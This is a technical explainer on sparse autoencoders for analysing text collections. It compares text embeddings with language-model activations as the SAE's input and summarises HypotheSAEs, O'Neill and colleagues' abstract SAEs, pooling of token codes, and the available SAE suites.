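# Sparse autoencoders for analysing text datasets: text embeddings or a language model's activations as the source

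## Sparse codes and the two kinds of vector they come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a dense vector, a list of numbers that are almost all nonzero, into a much longer list in which only a few are nonzero. Each number in the longer list is called a latent. A latent is zero for most inputs and often tracks one concept that a person can name, such as tax cuts or climate change. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to find out what those models represent, but SAEs can also help analyse large collections of text. An analyst obtains vectors for every text and passes them through an SAE to get a table with one row per text and one column per latent.

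The vectors can be text embeddings or language model activations. A text embedding is one vector for a whole text, produced by an encoder that is usually trained to place related texts close together. An activation is a language model's hidden-state vector at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes the text.

### What an analyst wants from a text collection

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, give typical questions such as what features of a restaurant review predict a low rating, or what features of a patient's clinical notes predict cancer. An analyst with a collection of a language model's answers may want to know how they differ from an earlier model's. Nobody can name the relevant concept in advance in these cases, so the analyst needs a list of candidate concepts in plain words and a record of which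 texts contain each.

Counting words, or short runs of words, takes little compute and is transparent. A topic model condenses the counts by grouping words that tend to occur together. Both methods return lists of words or documents, and Movva and colleagues point out that a domain expert still has to interpret them. Counts also miss concepts that have no fixed vocabulary. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) shows a latent for criticism of inaction by Congress. It activates on "Doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do" and on "There is no action whatsoever in this bill", which have almost no words in common.

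Dense embeddings do place such sentences close together, which makes them good for fast search and grouping. But neither the distance between two vectors nor their individual coordinates show why two texts are close or far apart. This is because each concept is spread over many coordinates, each of which also encodes many other concepts, as O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. An analyst who wants to group texts by tone and ignore their subject therefore can't do so by keeping some coordinates and dropping others.

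That leaves annotation by a language model, which can handle any concept that fits into a prompt. But checking 10,000 texts for 1,000 concepts takes ten million judgements, whereas one pass through an SAE gives the values of all latents for a text. A language model can also propose the concepts, but it can only take in a limited amount of text at a time. Its answers can be unstable too. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted correlations in a collection and found that a language model could miss them after the texts were just reshuffled.

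### How a sparse autoencoder works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. An SAE instead uses a wide layer, usually with more latents than the input has dimensions, and allows only a few latents to be active at a time. Peng and colleagues explain the intuition that a dataset may span many concepts, while a single sentence contains very few.

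SAEs are wide because a single neuron in a neural network can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains such mixtures by proposing that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using a separate direction for each concept. These directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few concepts occur together. An SAE is an attempt to recover them.

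Let *x* be the input vector. The encoder holds one direction per latent. It takes the dot product of the input with each direction, adds an offset, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function):

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

The decoder holds a second set of directions and adds them up, each multiplied by the value of its latent:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

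Training adjusts both sets of directions to reduce the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary size, and *z* is the sparse code. Nothing so far makes *z* sparse, so the design needs a further rule. One option adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values times a constant λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

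The other option, TopK, leaves the loss alone and keeps only the *k* largest latents for each input, setting the rest to zero.

Suppose an autoencoder with three latents receives the input (3, 1). All offsets are zero, TopK uses *k* = 1, and the encoder and decoder share the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The dot products of the input with these directions, or pre-activations, are 3, 1 and 0.7 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.8. TopK keeps only the 3, so the code is (3, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the first direction by 3 and returns (3, 0). The squared error is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 0)² = 1.

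Raising *k* to 2 makes the reconstruction worse in this untrained example. The code becomes (3, 0, 2.8) and the reconstruction becomes (4.96, 1.96). The error rises to about 4.8 because the first and third directions overlap, so both account for the same part of the input. Training reduces this double counting by adjusting the directions so that the contributions of the active latents add up to roughly the input.

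The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of active latents. In the same example, if only the first latent is active, with value *c*, the loss is (3 − *c*)² + 1 + λ*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the latent settles at 2.5, although 3 would reconstruct the input better. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK. TopK also lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, without tuning λ. In their tests on GPT-2 small, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 design at equal sparsity, and the gap grew with dictionary size. O'Neill and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both use TopK for text embeddings.

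A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a useful code. If we add a fourth latent to the example, with a unit-length direction pointing at (3, 1), its pre-activation is about 3.16, TopK selects it, and the error drops to zero. An SAE with enough latents could do this for every text in a collection, but each code would do little more than identify its text. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE with *k* = 1, which could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal no structure. Analysts therefore judge an SAE by its latents as well as its error.

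Some latents may also stop activating during training and stay inactive, or "dead". Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and TopK designs commonly add an auxiliary loss to reactivate dead latents. The remaining latents are only numbered columns until a separate step labels each one with a short description in natural language. Usually a language model writes the label by comparing texts that activate the latent with texts that do not.

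### How a text embedding and an activation arise

*Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022) describes a common recipe for embeddings. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns the text into one output vector per token, and the average of these becomes the embedding. Training uses pairs of texts that belong together. For a text *q*, its partner *p* and a set of unrelated texts *p<sub>j</sub>*, the loss is

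$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)}}{e^{s(q,p)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)}}$$

where *s* is a similarity score computed from the two embeddings. The loss falls as the partner's score rises above the scores of the unrelated texts. Whatever distinguishes partners from strangers, often their subject, therefore helps the encoder, while a detail that partners seldom share does little for it. An embedding SAE takes these vectors as input, one per text. O'Neill and colleagues and Movva and colleagues both used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which gives 1,536 numbers whether the text is a headline or an abstract.

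Activations come from a language model, which has a different task, predicting the next token. Each layer updates a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and a researcher can copy that vector at any layer. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected the activations to contain many features without yet being very specialised for next-token prediction. A 300-token review yields 300 vectors at one layer, which an activation SAE turns into 300 codes.

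To get one code per text, the analyst has to pool the codes of its tokens. Jiang and colleagues take the highest value that each latent reaches on any token. The language model is only a reader model here and need not have written the texts, so one reader with its SAE can process the answers of many other models. The subject model is the model whose behaviour the analyst wants to understand, and it may or may not be the same model as the reader.

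### From inspecting models to analysing data

Sparse dictionary learning, the mathematics behind SAEs, dates from the 1990s. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to the activations of models with 70 and 410 million parameters, and Bricken and colleagues followed a month later with a one-layer model. In May 2024 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June Gao and colleagues presented an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. A researcher at the software company Notion had already trained SAEs on sentence embeddings between December 2023 and February 2024, and in August 2024 O'Neill and colleagues published SAEs trained on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. In 2025 work on both embedding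 and activation SAEs turned towards data analysis. Movva and colleagues used embedding SAEs to find concepts that predict an outcome, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applied activation SAEs to economics, and Jiang and colleagues built a general toolkit on activations. Meanwhile, enthusiasm for using SAEs to control models had cooled. Peng and colleagues recount two large evaluations in which simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting concepts chosen beforehand. In one of them, simple baselines also beat SAEs at steering a model towards such concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody had specified. In 2026, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds control variables to the method of Movva and colleagues, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors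 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses activation SAEs to detect machine-written text.

### What changes along with the source

Moving from embeddings to activations looks like a single change. In published work it usually brings four.

The most visible difference is that an embedding encoder produces one vector per text, while a language model produces one per token. The encoder combines the tokens before the SAE, and the activation route combines them afterwards. Suppose a latent for skin rashes has the value 5 on one token of a 100-token complaint and zero on the others. Its maximum is 5 and its average is 0.05. The maximum preserves the signal, but it can also score a passing mention as high as the main theme. An embedding need not dilute the rash as badly as the average does, since each output vector of a transformer can carry information about the whole text, but its fixed number of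 dimensions must also represent everything else in the complaint.

The two kinds of model also differ in their training objective. Predicting the next token depends on spelling and punctuation as well as meaning, and Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for apostrophes in different contexts. Such detail matters less when training an encoder for similarity. Embedding models and language models are often closely related, though. The Qwen3 Embedding models, for example, were adapted from the Qwen3 language models (*Yalda-Embedding*, 2026). In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025), less than an hour of fine-tuning on one graphics card turned a Llama model with a billion parameters into an embedding model that slightly outscored Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on eight English clustering datasets. An experimenter could therefore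 keep the base model fixed and vary only the objective.

The two kinds of vector usually come from models of different sizes. Jiang and colleagues run their texts through Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses embedding models that include EmbeddingGemma, with 300 million parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. If codes from Llama capture a subtle concept that a small embedding model misses, the difference in size may be the whole explanation.

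SAEs for embeddings also tend to be trained on the collection under study, while those for activations tend to be ready-made. Movva and colleagues train on the collection they are studying, and O'Neill and colleagues trained separate SAEs for astronomy and computer science. Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with 65,536 latents, which the company Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations. The amount of training data helps explain this difference. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 153,000 embeddings for computer science. An SAE trained on the study corpus can devote latents to topics specific to that corpus, such as the one for North Dakota and its communities that Peng and colleagues list from Congressional speeches. A ready-made SAE offers the same labelled latents for every dataset, but may have none for a concept that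 was rare in its training data. Neither source requires its usual choice of training data. The Notion project, for instance, trained its embedding SAEs on 31 million sentences from a general corpus.

These differences limit what a comparison can establish, and so does the choice of baseline. Most published comparisons, including the clustering and retrieval tests by Jiang and colleagues, set codes from an activation SAE against raw dense embeddings, with no SAE trained on the embeddings. A better result for the activation SAE supports using sparse codes over dense vectors for that task, but doesn't show whether an embedding SAE would have done as well. The abstract of *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* does compare the two kinds of SAE, and reports higher interpretability scores for embedding SAEs. Such scores need care because the tests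 behind them can differ. O'Neill and colleagues have a model judge whether a whole abstract activates a latent, while Cunningham and colleagues correlate predicted with actual activation values. A label may score well on the easier test without being the better description.

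## Training a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings

An embedding is already one vector per text, so an SAE trained on embeddings needs no pooling and can be small. HypotheSAEs, a complete procedure that Movva and colleagues built on such an SAE, takes texts that each come with an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, and returns short descriptions of concepts that predict the outcome. Each description is a hypothesis because the procedure finds it in one part of the data and must still test it on another.

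### From texts to hypotheses

HypotheSAEs applies the TopK design to the embedding *e<sub>i</sub>* of each text *i*. With *M* latents, the code is

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e_i - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}))$$

and the decoder rebuilds the embedding from it as *ê<sub>i</sub>*. ReLU drops any of the *k* selected values that are negative, so a text has at most *k* active latents. Movva and colleagues start *b<sub>pre</sub>* at the geometric median of the training embeddings, a central point that outliers hardly move, and hold every decoder direction at length one. Without that rule, the SAE could double a direction and halve the latent's value with no effect on the reconstruction, and the values of different latents would not be comparable.

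A latent that TopK never selects contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss cannot change it and it stays dead. The auxiliary loss fixes this by taking up to 2*k* dead latents, those with the highest pre-activations, and training them to rebuild whatever the active latents missed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert W_{dec}\,z_i^{AuxK} - (e_i - \hat{e}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub><sup>AuxK</sup>* contains only the values of those dead latents. In the earlier three-latent example, TopK with *k* = 1 rebuilt (3, 1) as (3, 0) and missed (0, 1). If the second latent, with direction (0, 1), were dead, its pre-activation of 1 would rebuild the missing part exactly. A dead latent that pointed elsewhere would turn towards (0, 1) during training. The full loss adds 1/32 of this auxiliary term. A latent counts as dead if it has not been active for 256 training steps.

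Running all *N* texts through the trained SAE gives a table *Z* with *N* rows and *M* columns. A regression with an L1 penalty, known as the lasso, then picks the columns that predict the outcome *y*:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

The vector *β* has one coefficient per latent. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a binary search finds a λ that leaves exactly *H* nonzero, where *H* is the number of hypotheses the analyst wants. For a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression replaces linear regression. This step can also use other statistical models, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* adds its control variables here.

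One dataset comes from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article. The task is to predict which of two headlines drew more clicks. Movva and colleagues adapt the method slightly by subtracting one headline's code from the other's and running the selection on the differences. Because both headlines advertise the same article, latents for its subject should often cancel out, leaving differences of wording.

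GPT-4o then labels each selected latent using texts that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. Finally, GPT-4o-mini reads texts not used in the earlier steps and marks whether each labelled concept is present. A regression on these marks alone tests which hypotheses are supported. This test doesn't use the SAE, so a predictive latent can fail if its label is poor. Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much predictive power a label can lose relative to its latent.

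### Choosing the dictionary size and k

The dictionary size *M* limits how many concepts the SAE can learn across the corpus, and *k* limits how many it can use for one text. Movva and colleagues tried powers of two for both. For each pair they fitted the penalised regression with *H* nonzero coefficients, and they kept the pair that predicted best on validation texts. Their choices were:

| Dataset | Training texts | *M* | *k* | Texts per latent (*Nk*/*M*) |
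|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5 | about 8,000 articles | 32 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Wiki-15 | about 8,000 articles | 64 | 4 | 500 |
| Bills | about 17,000 bills | 64 | 4 | 1,100 |
| Headlines | about 14,000 headlines | 256 and 32 | 8 and 4 | 440 and 1,750 |
| Yelp | 200,000 reviews | 1,024 | 32 | 6,250 |
| Congress | 114,000 speech excerpts | 4,096 | 32 | 890 |

The last column gives the average number of texts that activate each latent. It equals *Nk*/*M*, because *N* texts with *k* active latents each produce *Nk* activations across *M* latents. If this average drops to a few dozen, many latents will have too few texts for a reliable label or a useful test.

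Only the Congress SAE has more latents than the embedding has dimensions. The others have fewer, unlike the very wide SAEs that researchers train on language models. Movva and colleagues can use narrow SAEs because they want concepts specific to one corpus rather than the features of all language.

Raising *M* alone spreads the same number of activations over more latents, so each latent activates less often and is usually more specific. Movva and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical SAE for restaurant reviews. With *M* = 16 and *k* = 4, it might have one latent for price, and with *M* = 32 it might have separate latents for high and low prices. If *k* is also raised to 8, each review's code can include details beyond its main subject, such as the number of exclamation marks. Raising either value also makes it more likely that some latents are redundant or have no clear meaning.

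In the *HypotheSAEs* code repository, Movva, Peng and colleagues suggest choosing *M* based on the size of the corpus and *k* based on the length and complexity of the individual texts. For a new corpus, they suggest *M* = 64 and *k* = 4 for about 1,000 texts, 256 and 8 for about 10,000, and 1,024 and 8 for about 100,000. With these settings, each latent is active on an average of roughly 60, 310 and 780 texts, respectively. For Congress, a corpus of about the same size as the largest of these, the paper used values of *M* and *k* four times as large.

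A large dictionary can also lose broad concepts. For example, it may have a latent for cheap cocktails during happy hour but none for prices in general. For Headlines, Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs of different sizes and used the regression to select latents from both, which improved prediction on the validation set.

A *Matryoshka* SAE combines several sizes of SAE in one model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes this design because larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often do worse on later tasks, and training many sizes separately takes a lot of compute. In the HypotheSAEs version, an SAE with 1,024 latents might reconstruct the embedding from its first 64 latents, from its first 256, and from all of them. Training minimises the average of the three losses. This favours broad concepts in the first 64 latents, because one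 of the reconstructions uses only those.

The code also offers Batch TopK, which selects the strongest activations across a batch of texts during training. This lets a complicated headline use more than *k* latents and a short one use fewer. The published results use neither Batch TopK nor the Matryoshka version, and Movva and colleagues note that they have not yet tested the Matryoshka version thoroughly.

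### How well the hypotheses held up

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters embeddings and treats each cluster as a topic. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from embeddings, then has a language model describe the network's neurons and refine the descriptions over ten rounds. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses directly. None of the three uses an SAE, so the comparison cannot show whether an activation SAE would have done better.

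The first three tests have known answers. Wiki-5 and Wiki-15 use Wikipedia articles that editors sorted into narrow categories. An article is labelled positive if it belongs to one of the five most common categories (Wiki-5) or the fifteen most common (Wiki-15). Each method has to recover those categories from the positive and negative labels alone. Bills is built the same way, using the five most common subtopics of bills in the US Congress.

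The table gives three scores per test. F1 combines precision and recall to measure how well the texts that match a hypothesis overlap with the true category. Surface similarity is GPT-4o's rating of whether the hypothesis and the category name mean the same thing (1), are related (0.5) or are distinct (0). AUC measures how well all the hypotheses together separate positive from negative texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

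| Method | F1 (Wiki-5 / Wiki-15 / Bills) | Surface similarity (same order) | AUC (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.89 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.43 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.79 / 0.85 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.30 / 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.77 / 0.74 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.70 |

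HypotheSAEs has the best score in eight of the nine columns of numbers, and BERTopic has the best score in the other, surface similarity for Bills. The quality of individual matches varies. On Wiki-5, the hypothesis about episodes of *The Simpsons* reached an F1 of 0.92. The one about hurricanes and tropical storms got the maximum score for surface similarity but an F1 of only 0.52. The true category was Atlantic cyclones, so the label was probably too broad and picked out many texts outside that category.

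The other three datasets have real outcomes: clicks for Headlines, star ratings for Yelp, and the speaker's party for Congress. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues put all 20 into one regression on held-out texts and counted those that were significant at a threshold of 0.0025, which corrects for testing 20 hypotheses. They measured how well the hypotheses predicted the outcomes using AUC for Headlines and Congress, and for Yelp using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the hypotheses explain.

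| Method | Headlines (significant / AUC) | Yelp (significant / R²) | Congress (significant / AUC) | Congress time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | 18 min, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | 3 min, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | 905 min, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | 575 min, $11.02 |

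In total, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. According to the HypotheSAEs hypotheses, headlines drew more clicks if they referred to being surprised or shocked, and fewer if they asked the reader a direct question. Only HypoGeniC outperformed HypotheSAEs at prediction, and only on Yelp. Movva and colleagues point out that HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses there, such as one about disappointment with the overall dining experience, practically restate the star rating.

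At least four of the 15 significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs lists for Yelp reviews describe bad behaviour by staff in slightly different words. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even near-synonyms can each add enough to be significant, so the number of significant hypotheses can overstate the number of distinct ideas.

The comparison also wasn't entirely equal. NLParam and HypoGeniC need a language model to read every training text, so Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 texts, a fraction of the Yelp and Congress datasets. HypoGeniC also used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to propose its hypotheses. But the limit on texts reflects a real difference in cost, since running either method on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost over $500, compared with about $1 for HypotheSAEs.

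Much of the cost of HypotheSAEs comes from writing three candidate labels per latent and scoring them. With a single unscored label, the Congress run took 8 minutes, cost $0.15 at January 2025 prices, and produced 14 significant hypotheses instead of 15. The repository now uses GPT-5.2 to write labels and GPT-5-mini to check them. According to the repository, a run on 20,000 Yelp reviews costs about $0.40. Testing 20 hypotheses on 2,000 held-out reviews takes 40,000 judgements and costs another $3.50.

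Movva and colleagues also checked whether the hypotheses add to earlier research. For Congress, they started from 300 partisan phrases that economists had identified in the same speeches. The phrases alone predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 0.74. Of those 33, 28 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. Some of the gain comes from context that the hypotheses include and the phrases lack. For example, the phrase "oil companies" suggests a Democratic speaker but doesn't show the speaker's attitude, while the matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

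The SAE seems to matter too. Peng and colleagues report that selecting coordinates directly from the raw embeddings led to worse hypotheses, which is evidence for using sparse codes rather than dense vectors from the same encoder.

### Splitting, families and scaling in scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with much larger dictionaries and without an outcome to predict. Their SAEs for astronomy and computer science have 3,072 to 12,288 latents, with *k* from 16 to 128.

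The reconstruction error fell predictably as the dictionary grew. With *n* latents and a fixed *k*, it followed

$$L(n) = c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

with α between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes only about 8 to 12% of the error. Doubling *k* did more. For computer science with 3,072 latents, going from *k* = 16 to *k* = 32 lowered the normalised error from 0.228 to 0.183, a cut of a fifth. The error also fell as a power of the compute spent on training. Such curves let an analyst predict the error of a larger SAE, but not whether its latents will be more useful. The labels that O'Neill and colleagues generated in fact predicted activations less well as *k* and *n* rose.

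To see what the extra latents represent, O'Neill and colleagues matched each latent in a larger SAE to the latent in a smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. Some concepts hardly changed, such as O-type stars, which have a latent with almost the same direction in all three of their main astronomy SAEs. Other concepts split into narrower ones. For example, all three SAEs have a general latent for periodicity, but the largest also has more specific latents, such as one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of very bright galactic centre.

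The matching can also suggest a split where there is none. The nearest match for latents on Lyman break galaxies and on Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models was a latent on luminous blue variables, a type of star. The three subjects are unrelated, but O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the latents matched because the subjects' abbreviations (LBG, LTB and LBV) are spelled similarly. To check whether a latent has split, an analyst should therefore compare the texts that activate the latents as well as their directions.

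With *k* = 16, more than 1,100 latents of the 3,072-latent SAE had close counterparts in SAEs two and three times as large. The number dropped sharply at higher *k*. Concepts that reappear at several sizes depend less on the analyst's settings, so they are safer to use in further analysis.

Feature families are groups of related latents within a single SAE. To find them, O'Neill and colleagues first discard latents with unreliable labels. They then calculate how often two latents are active in the same abstracts, relative to how often one of them is active, and use this to link latents, keeping the strongest links that do not form a loop. Each link points from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, so broad latents become parents of narrower ones. They then remove the parents and repeat the search to find smaller families. In the astronomy SAE, one family on machine learning includes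 latents for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

A typical family of latents has five to seven members. In the smallest astronomy SAE, children were active together with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other, as expected in a hierarchy. In the largest computer science SAE, the ratio was only 1.2. Families can help an analyst count at a broader level than single latents, but only 23% to 41% of latents, depending on the SAE, belonged to a family with a reliable shared description.

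O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether changing a latent has the effect that its label implies. They took 50 search queries per field, set one active latent to zero, raised an unrelated one, and searched with the decoded vector. A language model then tried to identify the changed concepts from the search results. For edits that moved the query equally far, it identified them correctly about 20% more often than when another model had rewritten the query in words. The test used only latents with very reliable labels, so the result may not hold for other latents.

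Latents from SAEs trained on separate corpora are hard to match, so they don't provide a common vocabulary. Ten pairs of latents from the two fields had almost identical directions but little overlap in meaning. For example, one pair matched a latent for substructure in dark matter and galaxies with a latent for subgraphs and their representations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* avoids this problem by using an SAE trained on an external corpus.

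### Signs of a failed run

Before training an SAE, an analyst can fit a simple regression from the raw embeddings to the outcome. If the regression has no predictive power on held-out texts, HypotheSAEs will probably find no signal either. If it does predict the outcome, repeating the regression after each step shows where signal is lost. Movva and colleagues repeated it with the full SAE codes, then with the 20 selected latents, and finally with the labelled concepts. On Headlines, the SAE caused the biggest loss, lowering AUC by 0.08. On Yelp, labelling caused most of the loss, lowering R² by 0.06. On Congress, most of the loss came from keeping only 20 latents, which suggests that the speeches contain more than 20 useful concepts.

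**Dead and duplicate latents.** A dead latent is easy to spot because its column contains only zeros. O'Neill and colleagues saw dead latents only with *k* = 16, and all of them recovered before training ended. Duplicates are harder to spot. Typical signs are near-identical labels, strongly correlated columns or decoder directions that almost coincide. The lasso accounts for overlap between latents. The repository also offers a faster method that ranks each latent by its own correlation with the outcome, but this can select several versions of one concept. The documentation is inconsistent about which method is the default, so it is safer to set the method explicitly.

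When a corpus is too small for the dictionary, the error keeps falling on training texts but stops falling on validation texts. Movva and colleagues stop training once the validation loss has not improved for five epochs. On Headlines, larger SAEs did not predict better, even though the loss might suggest using one. Perhaps about 14,000 headlines were too few to train them. If so, a smaller dictionary or more texts from the same source would be a better remedy.

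**Topic crowding out style.** The squared error favours latents that explain large and common differences between embeddings. If texts differ mainly in subject, topics can take up most of the dictionary and, with *k* = 4, fill a text's whole code. The sign is that almost all the labels name topics, while the raw embeddings predict the outcome clearly better than the codes do. Some latents can still capture style. O'Neill and colleagues found latents for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories, and one Yelp hypothesis is about enthusiastic exclamation marks. Raising *k* or comparing texts on the same subject, as the Headlines design does, can make room for style.

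**Long texts in a single vector.** Many encoders accept up to 8,192 tokens, but an embedding has a fixed length, so it can lose more detail when the text is long. Movva and colleagues also give the labelling model only the first 256 words of a text. If a latent responds to a later passage, its label will look vague or wrong. For texts of more than about 500 words, the repository recommends using summaries or chunks of 250 to 500 words. Chunks of one text are not independent, so Movva and colleagues kept all excerpts from a speech in the same part of the data and tested on only one excerpt per speech.

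**Loss of the encoder.** An SAE works only with the encoder whose vectors it was trained to reconstruct. OpenAI provides text-embedding-3-small as an online service, and if the company withdrew it, an analyst could keep using stored embeddings but could not apply the SAE to new texts. The analyst would have to train and label a new SAE for any replacement encoder, even one that also has 1,536 dimensions, because its coordinates would have different meanings. An unannounced change to the encoder would be harder to notice, but the analyst could detect it by occasionally re-embedding a fixed set of texts. The HypotheSAEs code still supports OpenAI's encoder and also accepts models from the sentence-transformers library, which an analyst can store locally. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trained SAEs on vectors from a different encoder, SimLM, to interpret search results.

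## Getting document codes from a language model's activations

An analyst who works from activations has to choose a reader model, a layer and an SAE, and then pool the token codes into one code per text. The usual pooling method can give long and short texts very different codes.

### From tokens to one row per text

Jiang and colleagues take the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 50 and encode them with Goodfire's ready-made SAE, whose training data was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. About 121 of its 65,536 latents are active on an average token, so the token codes of a 300-token text have roughly 36,000 nonzero values in total. They reduce these to a single code by taking the maximum over tokens:

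$$v_j = \max_t z_{t,j}$$

Here *z<sub>t,j</sub>* is the value of latent *j* at token *t*. When only the presence of a concept matters, as in clustering or counting how many texts contain a concept, they binarise the code by setting every positive value to 1. For search they keep the values so they can rank texts by how strongly the relevant latents activate.

The reader model doesn't have to generate any text, so one forward pass per document is enough. The analyst can also stop that pass early, for example after 50 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B.

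Using one reader model for all texts, whoever wrote them, keeps their codes comparable because every text gets the same 65,536 columns. If an analyst instead used each model's own activations, every model would need its own SAE, and the latents of different SAEs would not match. The analyst would also need access to the models' internals, which developers of closed models don't offer. With a single reader, Jiang and colleagues could compare Grok-4 with nine other models using only their answers. The drawback is that any distinction the reader fails to represent, perhaps in a language it handles badly, will be missing from the codes of every text. The codes also describe how the reader processes a text, not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

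### Choosing a reader, a layer and an SAE

A ready-made SAE is made for one model and layer, so choosing the SAE largely determines which model and layer to use. Two large open suites of SAEs appeared in the year to May 2026. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. The table compares them with the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used.

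| Suite | Reader models | Layers | Latents per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 with 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters | All | 16,000 or 256,000, and up to 1 million at four layers | Text like Gemma's pretraining data, plus chats for the chat-tuned versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7B to 35B parameters | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | Qwen's internal pretraining data |
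| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 65,536 | Chatbot conversations |

An older suite for Gemma 2 is also still available, according to Google's *Gemma Scope* page. Fewer suites exist for newer models. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent project, covers all 64 layers of its model, but it was trained on code, so it is a doubtful choice for customer complaints. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Google DeepMind team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Analysts can't count on a suite for every new model, but this matters less for data analysis than for studying the model itself, because an older model can still process new texts.

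The analyst needs labels for the latents as well as the SAE's weights. The website Neuronpedia hosts labels for many open SAEs. On its *Qwen Scope* page, visitors can browse latents and search their descriptions, but they have to run their own texts through the SAEs on their own hardware.

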